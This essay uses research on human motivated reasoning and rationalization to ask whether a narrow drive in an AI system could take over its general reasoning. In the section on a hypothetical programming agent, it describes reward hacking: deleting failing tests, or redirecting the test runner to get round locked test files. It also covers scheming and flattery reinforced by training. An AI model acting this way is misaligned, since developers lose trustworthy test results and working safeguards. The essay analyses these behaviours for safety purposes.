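# Human motivated reasoning as a model for how a narrow drive can steer general intelligence

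## What it means for a desire to take over general reasoning

Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. People do it often, and mostly without noticing. For example, a woman playing a strategy game at half past midnight wants to keep going, though she has a meeting at nine. She asks herself whether she can play for another hour and easily finds reasons why she can: she slept well last night, she will mostly be listening at the meeting, and if she stops now she will only lie awake thinking about the game. All of this may be true, but if she had been filling in a tax return at the same hour, with the same meeting ahead, she would have gone to bed.

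A rather small desire has taken over abilities that normally serve her whole life and has biased the conclusions she reaches with them, although nobody deceived her and she did not set out to deceive herself. This pattern is relevant to artificial intelligence because an AI system can have broad abilities and generally cooperative behavior, along with one tendency that its makers never wanted.

### The basic terms

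The player's wish to go on is a *drive*, a standing or triggered tendency toward one kind of outcome. The word doesn't imply feeling, so it can apply to a computer program as well as to a person. *General reasoning* means the abilities to infer, search, plan and argue, which are not specific to any one goal. Drives vary a good deal in strength. Strong hunger, craving, pain or arousal puts a person in a *hot state*, the opposite of a *cold state*. The player is in a mildly hot state at most, and nothing about her is pathological.

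In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda defines motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task" and distinguishes two kinds of goal. An *accuracy goal* is the wish to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is. A *directional goal* is the wish to reach one particular conclusion. The player has both, since she wants to know whether she will be fit for work tomorrow and also wants the answer to be yes. Kunda argues that a directional goal biases which memories and rules come to mind, but that people's need for a presentable justification limits how far it can sway their reasoning.

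Kunda used "motivated reasoning" for the effects of both goals. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the field, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) note that most researchers now keep the term for cases in which a directional goal is strong and outweighs the accuracy goal, which is the sense that applies to the player. It is less clear whether a drive as slight as hers can produce the effect. Much of the research concerns politics and identity, but Hutmacher and colleagues list more ordinary triggers that other psychologists have proposed, including saving effort and enjoying what one is doing. They give the example of a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is bad for the health. The news may threaten the pleasure of the next cup, or it may threaten the drinker's idea of being a coffee person, in which case the self-image drives the reasoning and the pleasure is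 incidental. They leave the question open. The answer matters for any comparison with AI, because if motivated reasoning always needs a self-image to defend, a narrow drive alone may not be enough to trigger it.

*Rationalization* is the construction of reasons for a choice or belief that something else has already settled. If the player had started the next level before she thought of the easy meeting, the easy meeting is a rationalization. In a blog post, *A Theory of Rationalization*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) set four conditions: a person believes something, tries to justify the belief, comes to accept the justification as her grounds, and holds the belief from causes very different from those grounds. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) puts more emphasis on the search for reasons. Some factor with little bearing on the truth,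 such as self-interest, makes a person favor a conclusion, and the same factor then biases the search for support. In the paper's example, Dana receives a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. Dana walks away with it, reflecting that the newspaper seller is careless, that last week's papers were wet, and that everybody keeps wrong change. Dana would have thought it plainly wrong if a stranger had kept the money.

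Some psychologists use "rationalization" more narrowly. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) applies it to cases where someone acts and afterwards makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. For example, a person who has eaten the last cookie might explain that it was to spare everyone else the awkwardness. The action can come from instinct or habit, without a wish for any particular conclusion, so rationalization in this sense and motivated reasoning only partly overlap. The broader definition covers both Dana's case and the cookie example.

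*Goal shielding* is the suppression of competing goals while a person pursues one. *Forgetting all else*, by Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, describes it as an active goal making its alternatives less accessible. The player meant to ring her sister this evening, but the intention has not come to mind since ten o'clock. Shielding serves good goals as readily as bad ones, and it helps people finish tasks such as tax returns. But the better it keeps out distractions, the greater the risk of missing something important. *Conflict-Triggered Goal Shielding* (Goschke and Dreisbach, 2008) illustrates this with someone preparing a talk who needs to notice the smell of fire.

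### Bending of belief and recruitment of planning

So far the player's desire has affected only what she thinks. At ten to one she starts making arrangements to keep playing. She writes to ask a colleague whether the meeting could start at half past ten, lays out her clothes so that she can get up later, and puts on headphones because her partner has begun to stir.

A drive can have two effects on reasoning that are easy to confuse. The weaker is *bending of belief*, in which the drive changes what the reasoner concludes. The stronger is *recruitment of planning*, in which the drive directs general reasoning toward finding new ways to satisfy it. Either can occur alone. A player who has persuaded herself that tomorrow will be fine may keep playing without planning anything. Another may know that playing for an extra hour is a mistake and still move a meeting to make room for it.

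Making excuses takes skill, which is part of why it gets confused with planning. Schwitzgebel's blog post describes a nineteenth-century slave-owner who becomes a philosophy professor and has an answer to every argument he meets against slavery. His answers grow more sophisticated as his education proceeds, but his conclusion never changes. A fixed preference is directing a capable search, and this looks a good deal like planning. But the search produces reasons, and its effect is limited to what he believes and is prepared to defend. The player's message to her colleague, by contrast, changes the world so that the game can continue. A distorted belief may well lead to harmful action, as his certainly does, but the drive need not have devised that action.

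A biased conclusion is the sign that a drive has bent someone's reasoning, and one can detect the bias by holding the evidence fixed, removing the drive, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Schwitzgebel and Ellis ask whether the person would still have found those justifications good enough without the preference. They also ask whether, if those particular justifications had not been available, she would have kept about the same confidence and looked for others, as the slave-owner plainly would have. They rightly treat both questions as diagnostic aids rather than definitions, since a person with a strong wish sometimes has to give it up because no half-decent argument turns up, and an incurable rationalizer sometimes finds an excellent one.

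A convenient conclusion does not by itself prove that reasoning was motivated. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s reinterpreted the supposed evidence for motivated reasoning, arguing that people might reach flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more likely. Favoring a conclusion in advance can also be reasonable. Someone who reads that an ice cream manufacturers' group has found that ice cream lengthens life is right to look for a flaw in the study. To test whether a desire affected the reasoning, a comparison has to vary the desire while holding the evidence and background beliefs constant.

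The classic test of whether a desire has recruited general reasoning is to block the usual path to its goal and watch what happens. The test comes from William James, who compared Romeo with iron filings in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). The filings fly toward a magnet, and if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever. Romeo also goes straight toward Juliet, but if a wall separates them, he soon finds a way over or around it. James observed that the lover's end stays fixed while the path can vary indefinitely.

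James wanted a mark that separates minds from mechanisms, which is a weaker test than the one needed here. In one of his examples, a frog under an upturned jar of water explores restlessly until it comes upon the rim, but thrashing about might achieve as much. In another, a headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with the right foot, and if that foot is missing it will often use the left. A second reflex held in reserve would look the same. Evidence that a drive has recruited planning must therefore meet two further conditions. The means must never have served that drive before, which rules out a stock of habits, and they must fit the obstacle in a way that blind trial would rarely hit upon. The player's message meets both conditions if she has never before moved a meeting for a game. She learned to reschedule meetings at work, for other purposes.

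An agent's competence also needs to be distinguished from its willingness to use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measures it as a fraction. The numerator is the agent's average score minus the score of an agent acting at random. The denominator is the score the agent would get by fully using its relevant abilities, minus the same random score. If random action earns 10 points, full use of the agent's abilities would earn 50 and the agent actually earns 40, its goal-directedness is (40 − 10) / (50 − 10), or 0.75. A very capable agent that hardly tries therefore scores close to 0, below a weak agent that does its best and scores 1.

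Everitt and colleagues designed their score for tasks that somebody sets, but it could also measure progress toward whatever an unwanted drive favors, such as minutes of play. The score would be low if the drive left most of the agent's abilities unused, and near 1 if it had recruited them. The agent would have to be tested in an unfamiliar setting, because in a familiar one a well-worn habit could score just as high.

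Neither effect requires *scheming*, which means deliberately hiding one's aims from overseers as part of a plan to achieve those aims later. A child who goes to bed cheerfully at nine so that the parents will stop checking, and then plays until midnight, is scheming, but the player is not. When her desire biases her belief about whether she will be tired, she has no aim to hide, because as far as she can tell she is just working out the answer. Kunda holds that people generally do not realize that their goals are biasing their reasoning. When she moves the meeting she does have a plan, but she can carry it out in the open and may even tell the colleague why. Planning in service of a drive may come to include hiding, but it may equally well never require it.

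### How a language model acquires its abilities and its drives

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and estimates what text comes next. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of human writing, gradually adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. To predict the next line of a legal brief, a repair manual or an apology for a missed deadline, the model has to learn a good deal about how people argue, plan and make excuses.

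Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training. Recent gains in capability come increasingly from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report. Much of post-training is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times. A person, another model or an automatic check grades the attempts, and the training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A grader that sees only the result cannot tell why an attempt did well. If flattering the user got good ratings, the training strengthens flattery. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, for instance by altering the tests that a program is supposed to pass.

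Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called the *chain of thought*. This text can affect the answer, because the model takes in its own earlier words as it produces the next ones, and people can inspect it. But it may leave out some of what shaped the answer, just as the player's remarks about her easy meeting leave out the siege.

### Local flaw or adversary

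Suppose an AI model works as a programming agent that can edit files and run commands. It does careful, honest work on nearly everything, but it has one narrow drive to make the tests report success. The question is whether that drive affects only a small part of the model's work or can direct all of its abilities toward that goal.

A drive that remains a local flaw might bend an agent's conclusions, so that it reads an ambiguous error log as harmless or a doubtful repair as finished. It might also produce a fixed bad habit, such as deleting a test that fails, which developers can stop by locking the test files. If the drive can recruit planning, the agent gets around the lock by working out how the testing program finds its files and redirecting it to an easier set, with the same skill it brings to honest repairs. It might even describe the change in its report. It is disputed whether real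 models should be expected to do this, since general skills may serve whatever tendency is active, but a tendency instilled by training may be only a shallow reflex.

Developers should treat a model as an adversary if its narrow drive leads it to look for ways around safeguards, but not if the drive only biases its beliefs. A player who stays up too late gaming online, and who is good with routers, could set a timer on hers to cut the connection at midnight. If her desire to keep playing only convinces her that tomorrow's meeting doesn't matter, the timer works very well, because that belief won't restore the connection. The timer works much less well if the desire also gets her thinking about how to reset the router.

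Developers can count how often a local flaw occurs, patch it, and expect the damage in use to resemble the damage in testing. The flaw need not get worse as later versions become more capable. None of this holds for a drive that can use the model's planning ability. The model's past behavior shows only the routes it has needed so far to satisfy the drive, and closing one may lead it to search for another. Safeguards therefore have to withstand the best the model can do, which improves with each version. This is true even if the model is cooperative in every other respect and has never concealed anything, so a developer who checks only for scheming could miss the drive. Precautions such as isolating the model and checking every action make it slower and less useful, and they bring little benefit if the flaw was local.

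Some drives fall between these cases. Everitt and colleagues observe that many ethical principles depend on partial goal-directedness, such as the principle that people may make money but not by fraud. Most people's drives stay within such limits most of the time. The player will move a meeting for her game but would not forge a doctor's note. Developers who have seen an agent do the equivalent of moving the meeting would still have to find out what it would not do for its goal.

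## Theories of how a wish steers thought

The player can persuade herself that she will be fresh enough for a nine o'clock meeting, but not that nine o'clock is in the afternoon, even if she wishes it were. A theory of motivated reasoning has to explain both how wishes influence beliefs and what limits that influence. Ideally it would also explain why people reason this way at all, since a false belief about how tired she will be doesn't seem to help the player.

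### Building a case for the wish

In Kunda's theory, the process may well start with a loaded question. The player asks whether she will be all right in the morning, rather than how tired she will be, and searches her memory for an answer. The wish makes memories that support a yes easier to recall, so she remembers passing her driving test after four hours of sleep but not yawning through a sales presentation.

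The wish also affects which rules of inference she uses. If the presentation does come to mind, she may remind herself that a single bad morning proves very little. This sound principle applies equally to the driving test, but she doesn't use it there. She may even combine several memories into a new belief, such as that she does well on adrenaline. In Kunda's example, people who want to believe they will succeed academically may recall more of their successes than their failures, and then work out a theory of why their personality suits academic life.

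According to Kunda, the player can't believe whatever she likes, because people try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and adopt the conclusion only if they manage it. Her evidence about how well she copes with late nights is ambiguous enough for her to conclude that she'll be fine, but she has no evidence that would let her believe nine o'clock is in the afternoon. If she had dozed off in her last three morning meetings, she would probably have to admit that she needed the sleep, though she might keep playing anyway. Kunda infers this limit partly from how modest the effects in experiments tend to be. When experimenters led mostly extraverted subjects to think that introversion helps people succeed academically, the subjects saw themselves as less extraverted, but still as extraverts.

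Because the player does check her case, she feels objective. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase from the psychologists Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg. Her memories may be true and her case fairly good. But she doesn't realize that she has looked at only part of what she knows, that a different wish would have brought up different memories, or that on another evening she might have justified the opposite conclusion.

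Motivated reasoning may not always require the illusion of objectivity. Cusimano and Lombrozo's *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* reports that people vary in how far they accept impartiality as a standard for belief, and sometimes approve of biased thinking. A father who gives more credit to his daughter's account of a playground quarrel than to the other child's may know he is being partial and think a father should be. Pointing out the bias won't change his mind, though it ought to unsettle someone whose confidence depends on feeling objective.

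It is also unclear how much of the bias comes from the wish itself. People who are testing an idea tend to look for instances that fit it, whether or not they want it to be true. For example, the same person remembers parties when asked whether she is extraverted and evenings with a book when asked whether she is introverted. Kunda therefore considers the possibility that a wish only determines which question people ask themselves, and that ordinary reasoning then produces the bias. If so, asking the player how she might come to regret the extra hour should remove most of her bias.

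But the wish may also keep her asking questions. If the driving test doesn't settle the matter, she may ask whether the meeting is unimportant, or whether her boss will be late. A single awkward question won't hold up a search like that for long. Kunda could not tell from the evidence available in 1990 whether a wish also has this effect.

Thinking harder doesn't necessarily reduce the bias either. Kunda suspected that adding a strong accuracy goal to a directional one often makes the bias worse. Someone facing serious consequences for a mistake puts more effort into the question, and some of that effort may go into a better justification for what she already wants to believe. When Kunda wrote, nobody had tested this properly.

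### When to stop looking

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues had proposed a simpler mechanism. As Kunda describes it, people with different goals go through essentially the same sequence of reasoning, but it "freezes" at different points. Kunda thought this too narrow, because a wish can also change which beliefs and rules come to mind. Still, simple arithmetic shows that stopping at a convenient moment can strongly affect the conclusion by itself.

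Suppose the player has five independent pieces of evidence, each equally likely to favor or oppose another hour of play. If she weighs all five and goes with the majority, she reaches the conclusion she wants 50% of the time.

Now suppose she stops as soon as the favorable side is ahead, and otherwise continues to the fifth piece and accepts the result. The first piece is favorable with probability 1/2, in which case she stops there. The favorable side first takes the lead at the third piece if the first piece is unfavorable and the next two are favorable, which has probability 1/8. It first takes the lead at the fifth piece in two of the 32 possible sequences of five (against, against, for, for, for; and against, for, against, for, for), which adds 1/16. She therefore reaches the conclusion she wants with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 11/16, or 68.75%.

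She has read every piece she looked at correctly and given each the same weight. Stopping early loses her no favorable verdicts, because whenever the full set favors her, the favorable side must have taken the lead at some point. It adds favorable verdicts in the 18.75% of cases where she stopped on an early lead that later evidence would have overturned. About 27% of her favorable conclusions (3 out of 11) would therefore have gone the other way if she had read on.

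The same calculation shows how her chance of getting the answer she wants depends on the facts. If each piece of evidence has only a 30% chance of being favorable, she gets that answer about 16% of the time by weighing all five pieces and about 39% of the time by stopping early. The wish helps, but she still usually has to go to bed. The difference between her chances with balanced evidence and with unfavorable evidence grows as she looks at more of it. If the evidence is evenly balanced and she can look at as much as she likes, the favorable side is certain to take the lead eventually. If the evidence is 70% against her, the chance that it ever takes the lead is only 3/7, or about 43%.

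This kind of bias is hard to detect from outside. Someone who checked the player's reasoning line by line would find no mistake. To detect the bias, an observer would have to know how long she would have kept thinking if the first piece of evidence had been unwelcome.

### Searching for thoughts that seem good

Kunda deliberately left aside how the mind represents motives, so her theory describes what a wish does to memory without explaining how the wish is able to affect it. Several writers have tried to explain this through reinforcement learning, which they believe shapes brains as well as computer programs.

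In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that the parts of the brain that control behavior learn from pleasure and pain, while the parts that work out what is there mostly don't. Someone who goes to lion country and gets mauled should become less inclined to go there, and reward learning has that effect. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant. If vision learned from reward in the same way, people would learn not to see lions, and the lions would eat them.

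The difficulty comes with activities that are both behavior and inquiry. Turning to look at a yellowish blob in the corner of one's eye, for example, is a behavior meant to find something out. Most people would look. Yet many people who suspect they are behind on their taxes can't bring themselves to open the budgeting program, because opening it has only ever been unpleasant. Alexander suggests that thinking about taxes or politics may run partly on brain circuits that reward can train. Even if only 5% of the process were trainable, that could be enough to teach a person not to check. On this view, motivated reasoning is reinforcement learning misapplied to belief. Alexander calls the anatomical part speculative.

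Several readers replied that reward learning needs no such division, since being eaten is much worse than being frightened and any sensible learner would learn to see the lion. In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander answers with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day and never sells. A green arrow feels good, a red one feels bad, and nothing later punishes a mistake about the color. The investor still doesn't start seeing red arrows as green, so something other than eventual punishment must keep wishes from changing what people see. Alexander allows that this could be a side effect of how vision learns, if the changes needed to turn red into green would spoil the rest of what a person sees.

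In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that wishes affect beliefs indirectly, by influencing what people pay attention to. In his account, the brain learns its model of the world by predicting sensory input and correcting the model when a prediction is wrong. Reward plays no direct part in this, so someone who opens an empty wallet sees that it is empty, however much she wants it to be full of cash. But reward does influence where people choose to look, what they read and what they dwell on. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news stories about violent socialists, read fifty of them and avoid thinking about how she selected them. She will then come to believe it sincerely through ordinary learning.

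Byrnes uses the word *valence* for how appealing or unappealing a thought is when a person has it. Appealing thoughts tend to stay and develop, while unappealing ones tend to give way to others. Someone who wants to open a coconut but doesn't know how keeps in mind the end of a plan, "and then the coconut is open", and tries out beginnings until one of them makes a plausible story. She keeps going because the ending is attractive, which makes every thought that includes it a little attractive too. Someone who tries to imagine how her own new product might fail has to keep in mind an ending she dislikes. Each thought is slightly unpleasant, so she gives up at the first excuse, which is why companies pay other people to attack their plans.

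The avoidance can begin well before the unwelcome thought. People learn from experience that engaging honestly with a good argument against a belief may leave them doubting it. Since they can plan ahead, the prospect of doubt makes the argument unappealing before they have read it. Avoiding unpleasant thoughts is thus a natural failure of a system that generally works well, and Byrnes doubts there is a practical way to build a capable mind in which desires have no effect on beliefs.

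Worry looks like a counterexample. A mother whose son is out past his curfew imagines an accident, then an arrest, then a murder, and she wants none of these to be true. Byrnes answers that anxiety captures attention involuntarily, as an itch does. She can dismiss each horrible thought, but the next one has to be about the same thing. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because someone defending it can attribute any persistent unwelcome thought to involuntary attention. The theory needs an independent way to tell when attention is involuntary.

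A feeling can also affect belief without any search. Byrnes holds that people sort things into categories partly by how much they like them. Someone who likes religion in general but dislikes Scientology tends to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. Similarly, the player may not count one more hour as "staying up late", a phrase she uses only for nights she regrets.

A related account proposes that people have two planners. The older one is short-sighted and suggests whatever promises something pleasant soon. The other evolved recently in humans. It considers the future, other people's opinions and what a person has learned she ought to do, and it can overrule the first. At half past midnight, the long-term planner favors going to bed. The short-term planner keeps searching for outputs that lead to more play, just as it would search for movements that lead to food, but now some of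 the outputs are arguments. One of them, that this isn't a natural place to stop, happens to satisfy the long-term planner, so the game continues. On this account, motivated reasoning is a defect that evolution hasn't had time to remove, and it need not ever have been useful.

This account does not easily explain why a gambler is convinced that his next lottery ticket will pay for itself, or why a runner overestimates her chances in a race next month, because neither belief brings an obvious short-term reward. If the reward is the pleasure of hope itself, the short-term planner ought to produce every kind of pleasant belief, including the belief that one's wallet is full. Byrnes's version explains the difference better. The gambler's hope persists because it is an appealing thought. Experience does little to correct it because even a realist expects most tickets to lose, whereas an empty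 wallet immediately contradicts the hope of cash.

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, puts the benefit of believing something into a formula. The model treats a belief as an unconscious decision in two stages. The first combines prior expectations with new evidence in the standard way, by Bayes' theorem, to give each hypothesis a probability. The second works out what the person stands to gain by accepting each hypothesis:

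expected value of accepting = (probability that it is true × value of accepting it if true) + (probability that it is false × value of accepting it if false)

The person then believes whichever hypothesis has the highest expected value. In one of Rigoli's illustrations, drastic climate change has a probability of only 0.2 given the evidence, and someone attaches a value of 10 to accepting it if it is real and 2 if it is not. The expected value of accepting it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If accepting that climate change is a hoax has an expected value of 2, this person will believe in climate change, even though the evidence makes the hoax four times as likely. The person's confidence is the difference between the two expected values, 1.6.

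The model can account for the gambler by including the pleasure of hoping in the values. But it gives up Kunda's limit, because its arithmetic doesn't require a presentable case for the belief. A high enough value could therefore outweigh almost any evidence, and it would be hard to explain why the player can't believe that nine o'clock is in the afternoon. Rigoli also notes that the debate over whether motivation shapes belief at all is far from settled, but finds the evidence that it does compelling.

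### Accounts that give the bias a function

In both Byrnes's account and the two-planner account, motivated reasoning is a by-product. Other theorists think it persists because it is useful, but they disagree about how it is useful.

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that self-deception evolved to make deceiving other people easier. A person who believes what she is saying shows none of the signs that can give a liar away, and she is spared the mental effort of keeping up a lie. Suppose the player's partner asks in the morning why she came to bed at two. The player will sound more convincing if she sincerely thinks she needed to unwind.

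*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) gives a different social explanation, which doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Mercier and Sperber distinguish reasoning, in which a person consciously considers reasons for a conclusion, from the unconscious inferences that supply most beliefs. They argue that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and evaluating arguments. Listeners have to guard against misinformation, so a speaker who can't rely on their trust has to give them reasons. Someone who wants to convince others will look for arguments that support her own side. This bias is harmless, and even efficient, when people who disagree talk to one another, because each person argues for one answer and leaves the others to find its faults. Mercier and Sperber report that about 10% of people solve a well-known logic puzzle alone, and about 80% solve it when working in groups.

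Problems arise when people reason alone and collect arguments in advance for opinions that others may challenge. Mercier and Sperber see motivated reasoning as this kind of preparation. If people can't find good arguments, they may retreat to a weaker claim that is easier to defend. In Kunda's theory, even people reasoning alone care whether their case would convince a neutral observer. Mercier and Sperber's view would explain this, since people may later have to present their case to a real observer.

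Cushman starts from actions, many of which come from instinct, habit or social convention rather than reasoning. Many of these actions are still sensible, because natural selection or long experience has shaped them. In Cushman's example, an infant crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then rationalizes what it did, it will arrive at that belief, which is true and which it can use in situations where the instinct doesn't operate. Rationalization is therefore a "useful fiction", because it attributes to the infant a reason it never had but improves its later reasoning.

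Psychologists usually explain rationalization by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their actions don't fit their beliefs and desires. Cushman accepts that the discomfort is real, but thinks it explains rationalization only as hunger explains eating, leaving open why people evolved to feel it. A person who wants the cookies in the kitchen and absent-mindedly walks into the living room would gain nothing by concluding that the cookies are in the living room. If all actions came from either good reasoning or plain error, rationalization would only spread the errors. Rationalization is useful because actions also have other sources, which contain information that reasoning lacks.

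The argument depends on how good those sources are. An instinct about heights has long kept infants alive, but the player's habit of starting another level may come more from a game designer who wanted her to keep playing. If she concludes from the habit that late nights suit her, she has learned something false. Altay and Mercier (2020) reply that the data don't show that rationalization improves people's reasoning or decisions, and that its function is instead to manage their reputations. Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalization sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate.

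Some of this disagreement arises because the theories answer different questions. Alexander points out that the usefulness of spotting predators explains why animals have eyes, but not how eyes work. Similarly, motivated reasoning might have evolved because self-deception helps people persuade others, and it might work through misapplied reinforcement. Alexander adds that natural selection can act only through genes, and that humans have about 20,000 of them, most coding for proteins with very basic jobs. An instruction such as "believe whatever helps you to persuade people" would be extremely difficult to encode in genes, and using a reward system that the brain already had would be far easier. Byrnes similarly thinks that the persuasion theory is probably true to some extent, but that motivated reasoning would exist even if it didn't help people persuade others.

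### Where the predictions differ

If motivated reasoning exists to deceive others, people should do it most when they have someone to deceive, especially someone good at detecting lies. But the player at half past midnight has no one to deceive. A defender of the theory can say that she is rehearsing for her partner, or that a habit formed in company persists in private, but these replies would fit almost any case. The theory also has trouble explaining why people make excuses when a prompt apology would clearly serve them better. The learning accounts explain both cases easily, because an excuse is more comfortable than an admission whether or not anyone believes the excuse.

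Mercier and Sperber's theory also needs an audience, at least an expected one, but unlike von Hippel and Trivers's, it predicts that the bias should affect the arguments people produce much more than their judgment of other people's arguments, provided that they are listening for information and have no position to defend. The player might therefore see at once what was wrong with her excuses if a friend used them to justify staying up late. Mercier and Sperber also expect reasoning to favor decisions that are easy to justify over decisions that are good. Sincerity is essential to von Hippel and Trivers's theory. A barrister who argues brilliantly for a client she thinks guilty is reasoning as Mercier and Sperber would expect, but she gains none of the advantages of self-deception.

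Byrnes predicts that the bias will depend on how quickly and personally mistakes hurt. People rarely deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella, because they will get wet if they are wrong. They often deceive themselves about politics, where a false belief does the believer almost no harm. But people also argue most about politics, so motivated reasoning there fits Mercier and Sperber's theory as well. A better test would be a question that takes years to answer and that nobody else will ever ask about, such as whether a private hobby is worth the time. Byrnes would expect plenty of motivated reasoning about it, while Mercier and Sperber would expect very little.

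The two-planner account ties the bias to whatever is enjoyable soon, so the player's bias should fade if the game server goes down for the night. It also implies that animals without a long-term planner don't reason this way, since nothing blocks their short-term plans. Byrnes allows for a wider range of wishes, including the wish to be right. If the player took enough pride in catching her own excuses, the mechanism that now produces them would also help her notice them.

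Of these theories, only Cushman's doesn't require an initial wish. The infant doesn't want heights to be dangerous. A man who flinches from a dog and then decides it must be vicious has rationalized his flinch by adopting a belief he would rather not have. If people regularly adopt unwelcome beliefs to fit their involuntary actions, that supports Cushman's theory and is hard to explain with any theory in which conclusions follow desires.

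The theories also differ in how much reason they give to expect that a wish that biases a belief will also lead to planning. Kunda deals only with how people form judgments and says little about what they do next. For Mercier and Sperber, reasoning produces arguments, so a wish that triggers it should produce better excuses, but getting the meeting moved would take some other process. In Byrnes's account, the same mechanism can do both. The player keeps "and then I can keep playing" fixed in her mind and searches for a beginning that fits, as she would with the coconut. That search could turn up the thought that she slept well last night or the idea of writing to her colleague.

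In the two-planner account, a good excuse resembles a plan because it is a new means of getting past an obstacle, in this case the player's own better judgment. But the short-term planner may not need to be clever. It could produce one thought after another until one works, which would make it more like James's frog under the jar than like Romeo. One test is how well the player's first excuse fits the objection it has to overcome. If she remembers the meeting and immediately thinks that half past ten would suit everyone better, trial and error is a poor explanation.

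## Laboratory experiments on what people come to believe

People can reach a conclusion they want without making any mistake in their reasoning, by stopping at a convenient moment, so experimenters have measured how long people keep looking. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez asked people to judge a student's intelligence by turning over cards, each with another piece of information about him, most of it unflattering. According to the blog Decision Science News, people who liked the student turned over card after card, hoping for something that would let them say something nice, while people who disliked him stopped after a few.

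Ditto and Lopez found the same pattern when they pretended to test people for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it would turn green. Some had been told that green meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color, so everyone saw the same result, but it was bad news only for the first group. People in that group watched the strip for much longer before they accepted the result.

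The finding fits the theory that people's wishes determine when they stop checking, but surprise could also explain it. Most people expect to be healthy, so a sign of disease is surprising as well as unwelcome, and it makes sense to check a surprising result more carefully.

### Surprise without a wish

In 2020 the psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued that many standard experiments on political reasoning cannot separate the effect of people's motives from the effect of their existing beliefs. People usually already believe what they would like to be true, so evidence that disappoints them also conflicts with those beliefs. Hutmacher and colleagues call this a problem of observational equivalence, because theories with and without motives predict the same data.

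Prior beliefs alone can have a large effect on how sound a study seems. Suppose that half of all studies are sound, and that a sound study reaches the right answer 90% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time. A traffic engineer is 90% sure that lower speed limits prevent accidents, and has no preference about whether they do. Given her belief, the chance that a sound study would support it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for a flawed one. If a new study supports her belief, the probability that it is sound is therefore 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5), or 62%. If it contradicts her belief, the probability is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or 26%.

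A colleague who is 90% sure of the opposite should rate the same two studies the other way round. An experimenter who saw only the ratings might well conclude that both engineers were defending a cherished opinion. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people scrutinize an argument harder when it conflicts with what they already believe, which fits this account.

One way to answer the objection is to measure beliefs and wishes separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment in which Celniker and Ditto (2024) asked participants whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it. The participants then rated the methods of a made-up study of the policy. Only some of them knew what the study had found, so the others couldn't mark down the methods because of an unwelcome finding. Both prior beliefs and wishes biased the ratings. This is fairly good evidence that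 wishes have an effect of their own, but measuring the two separately can't fully disentangle them, since a person's belief that a policy works may be either a cause or a result of her support for it.

Another approach is to ask people about something they have no prior belief about. *Belief in Hydroxychloroquine During the COVID‐19 Pandemic* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance. People who believed in hydroxychloroquine, a debunked treatment for COVID-19, and people who didn't read evidence about either hydroxychloroquine or "Drug A". The believers were more likely to endorse not only hydroxychloroquine but also Drug A, about which they had no opinion to defend. In the second experiment, they were also more favorable to a treatment unrelated to COVID-19. Some of what looks like defending a belief may therefore be a general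 tendency to approve of treatments.

Randomly assigning people to want different answers avoids most of these difficulties, because the groups will on average have started out with the same beliefs and general attitudes.

### Separating self-persuasion from lying

Even when an experiment assigns motives at random, people with something to gain may lie about what they believe. To separate lying from self-persuasion, *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) varied when participants learned about their incentive. Participants recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on the recommendation. Some learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others learned about it only after evaluating them privately.

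All the advisers saw the same information, could earn the same commission and had the same opportunity to lie for it. But an adviser who decides which investment is better before learning that the other one pays a commission must go against her judgment to earn it. An adviser who knows about the commission from the start can let it influence her judgment, and may then sincerely recommend the investment that pays it. If biased advice came only from a willingness to lie for money, it should make little difference when advisers learned about the commission.

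Advisers who learned about the commission before studying the investments were more likely to give biased advice, and the order also changed what they believed about the investments. The change in belief matters because the order could affect the advice of even a deliberate liar, who might find it harder to lie after forming a clear opinion. It also counts against the possibility that advisers who learned about the commission first simply didn't study the investments, since that would have left them with no opinion rather than one that suited their commission.

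Gneezy and colleagues also varied how easily advisers could justify the profitable recommendation. Biased advice persisted when advisers had only a minimal justification for it and disappeared when they had none, as Kunda's theory predicts.

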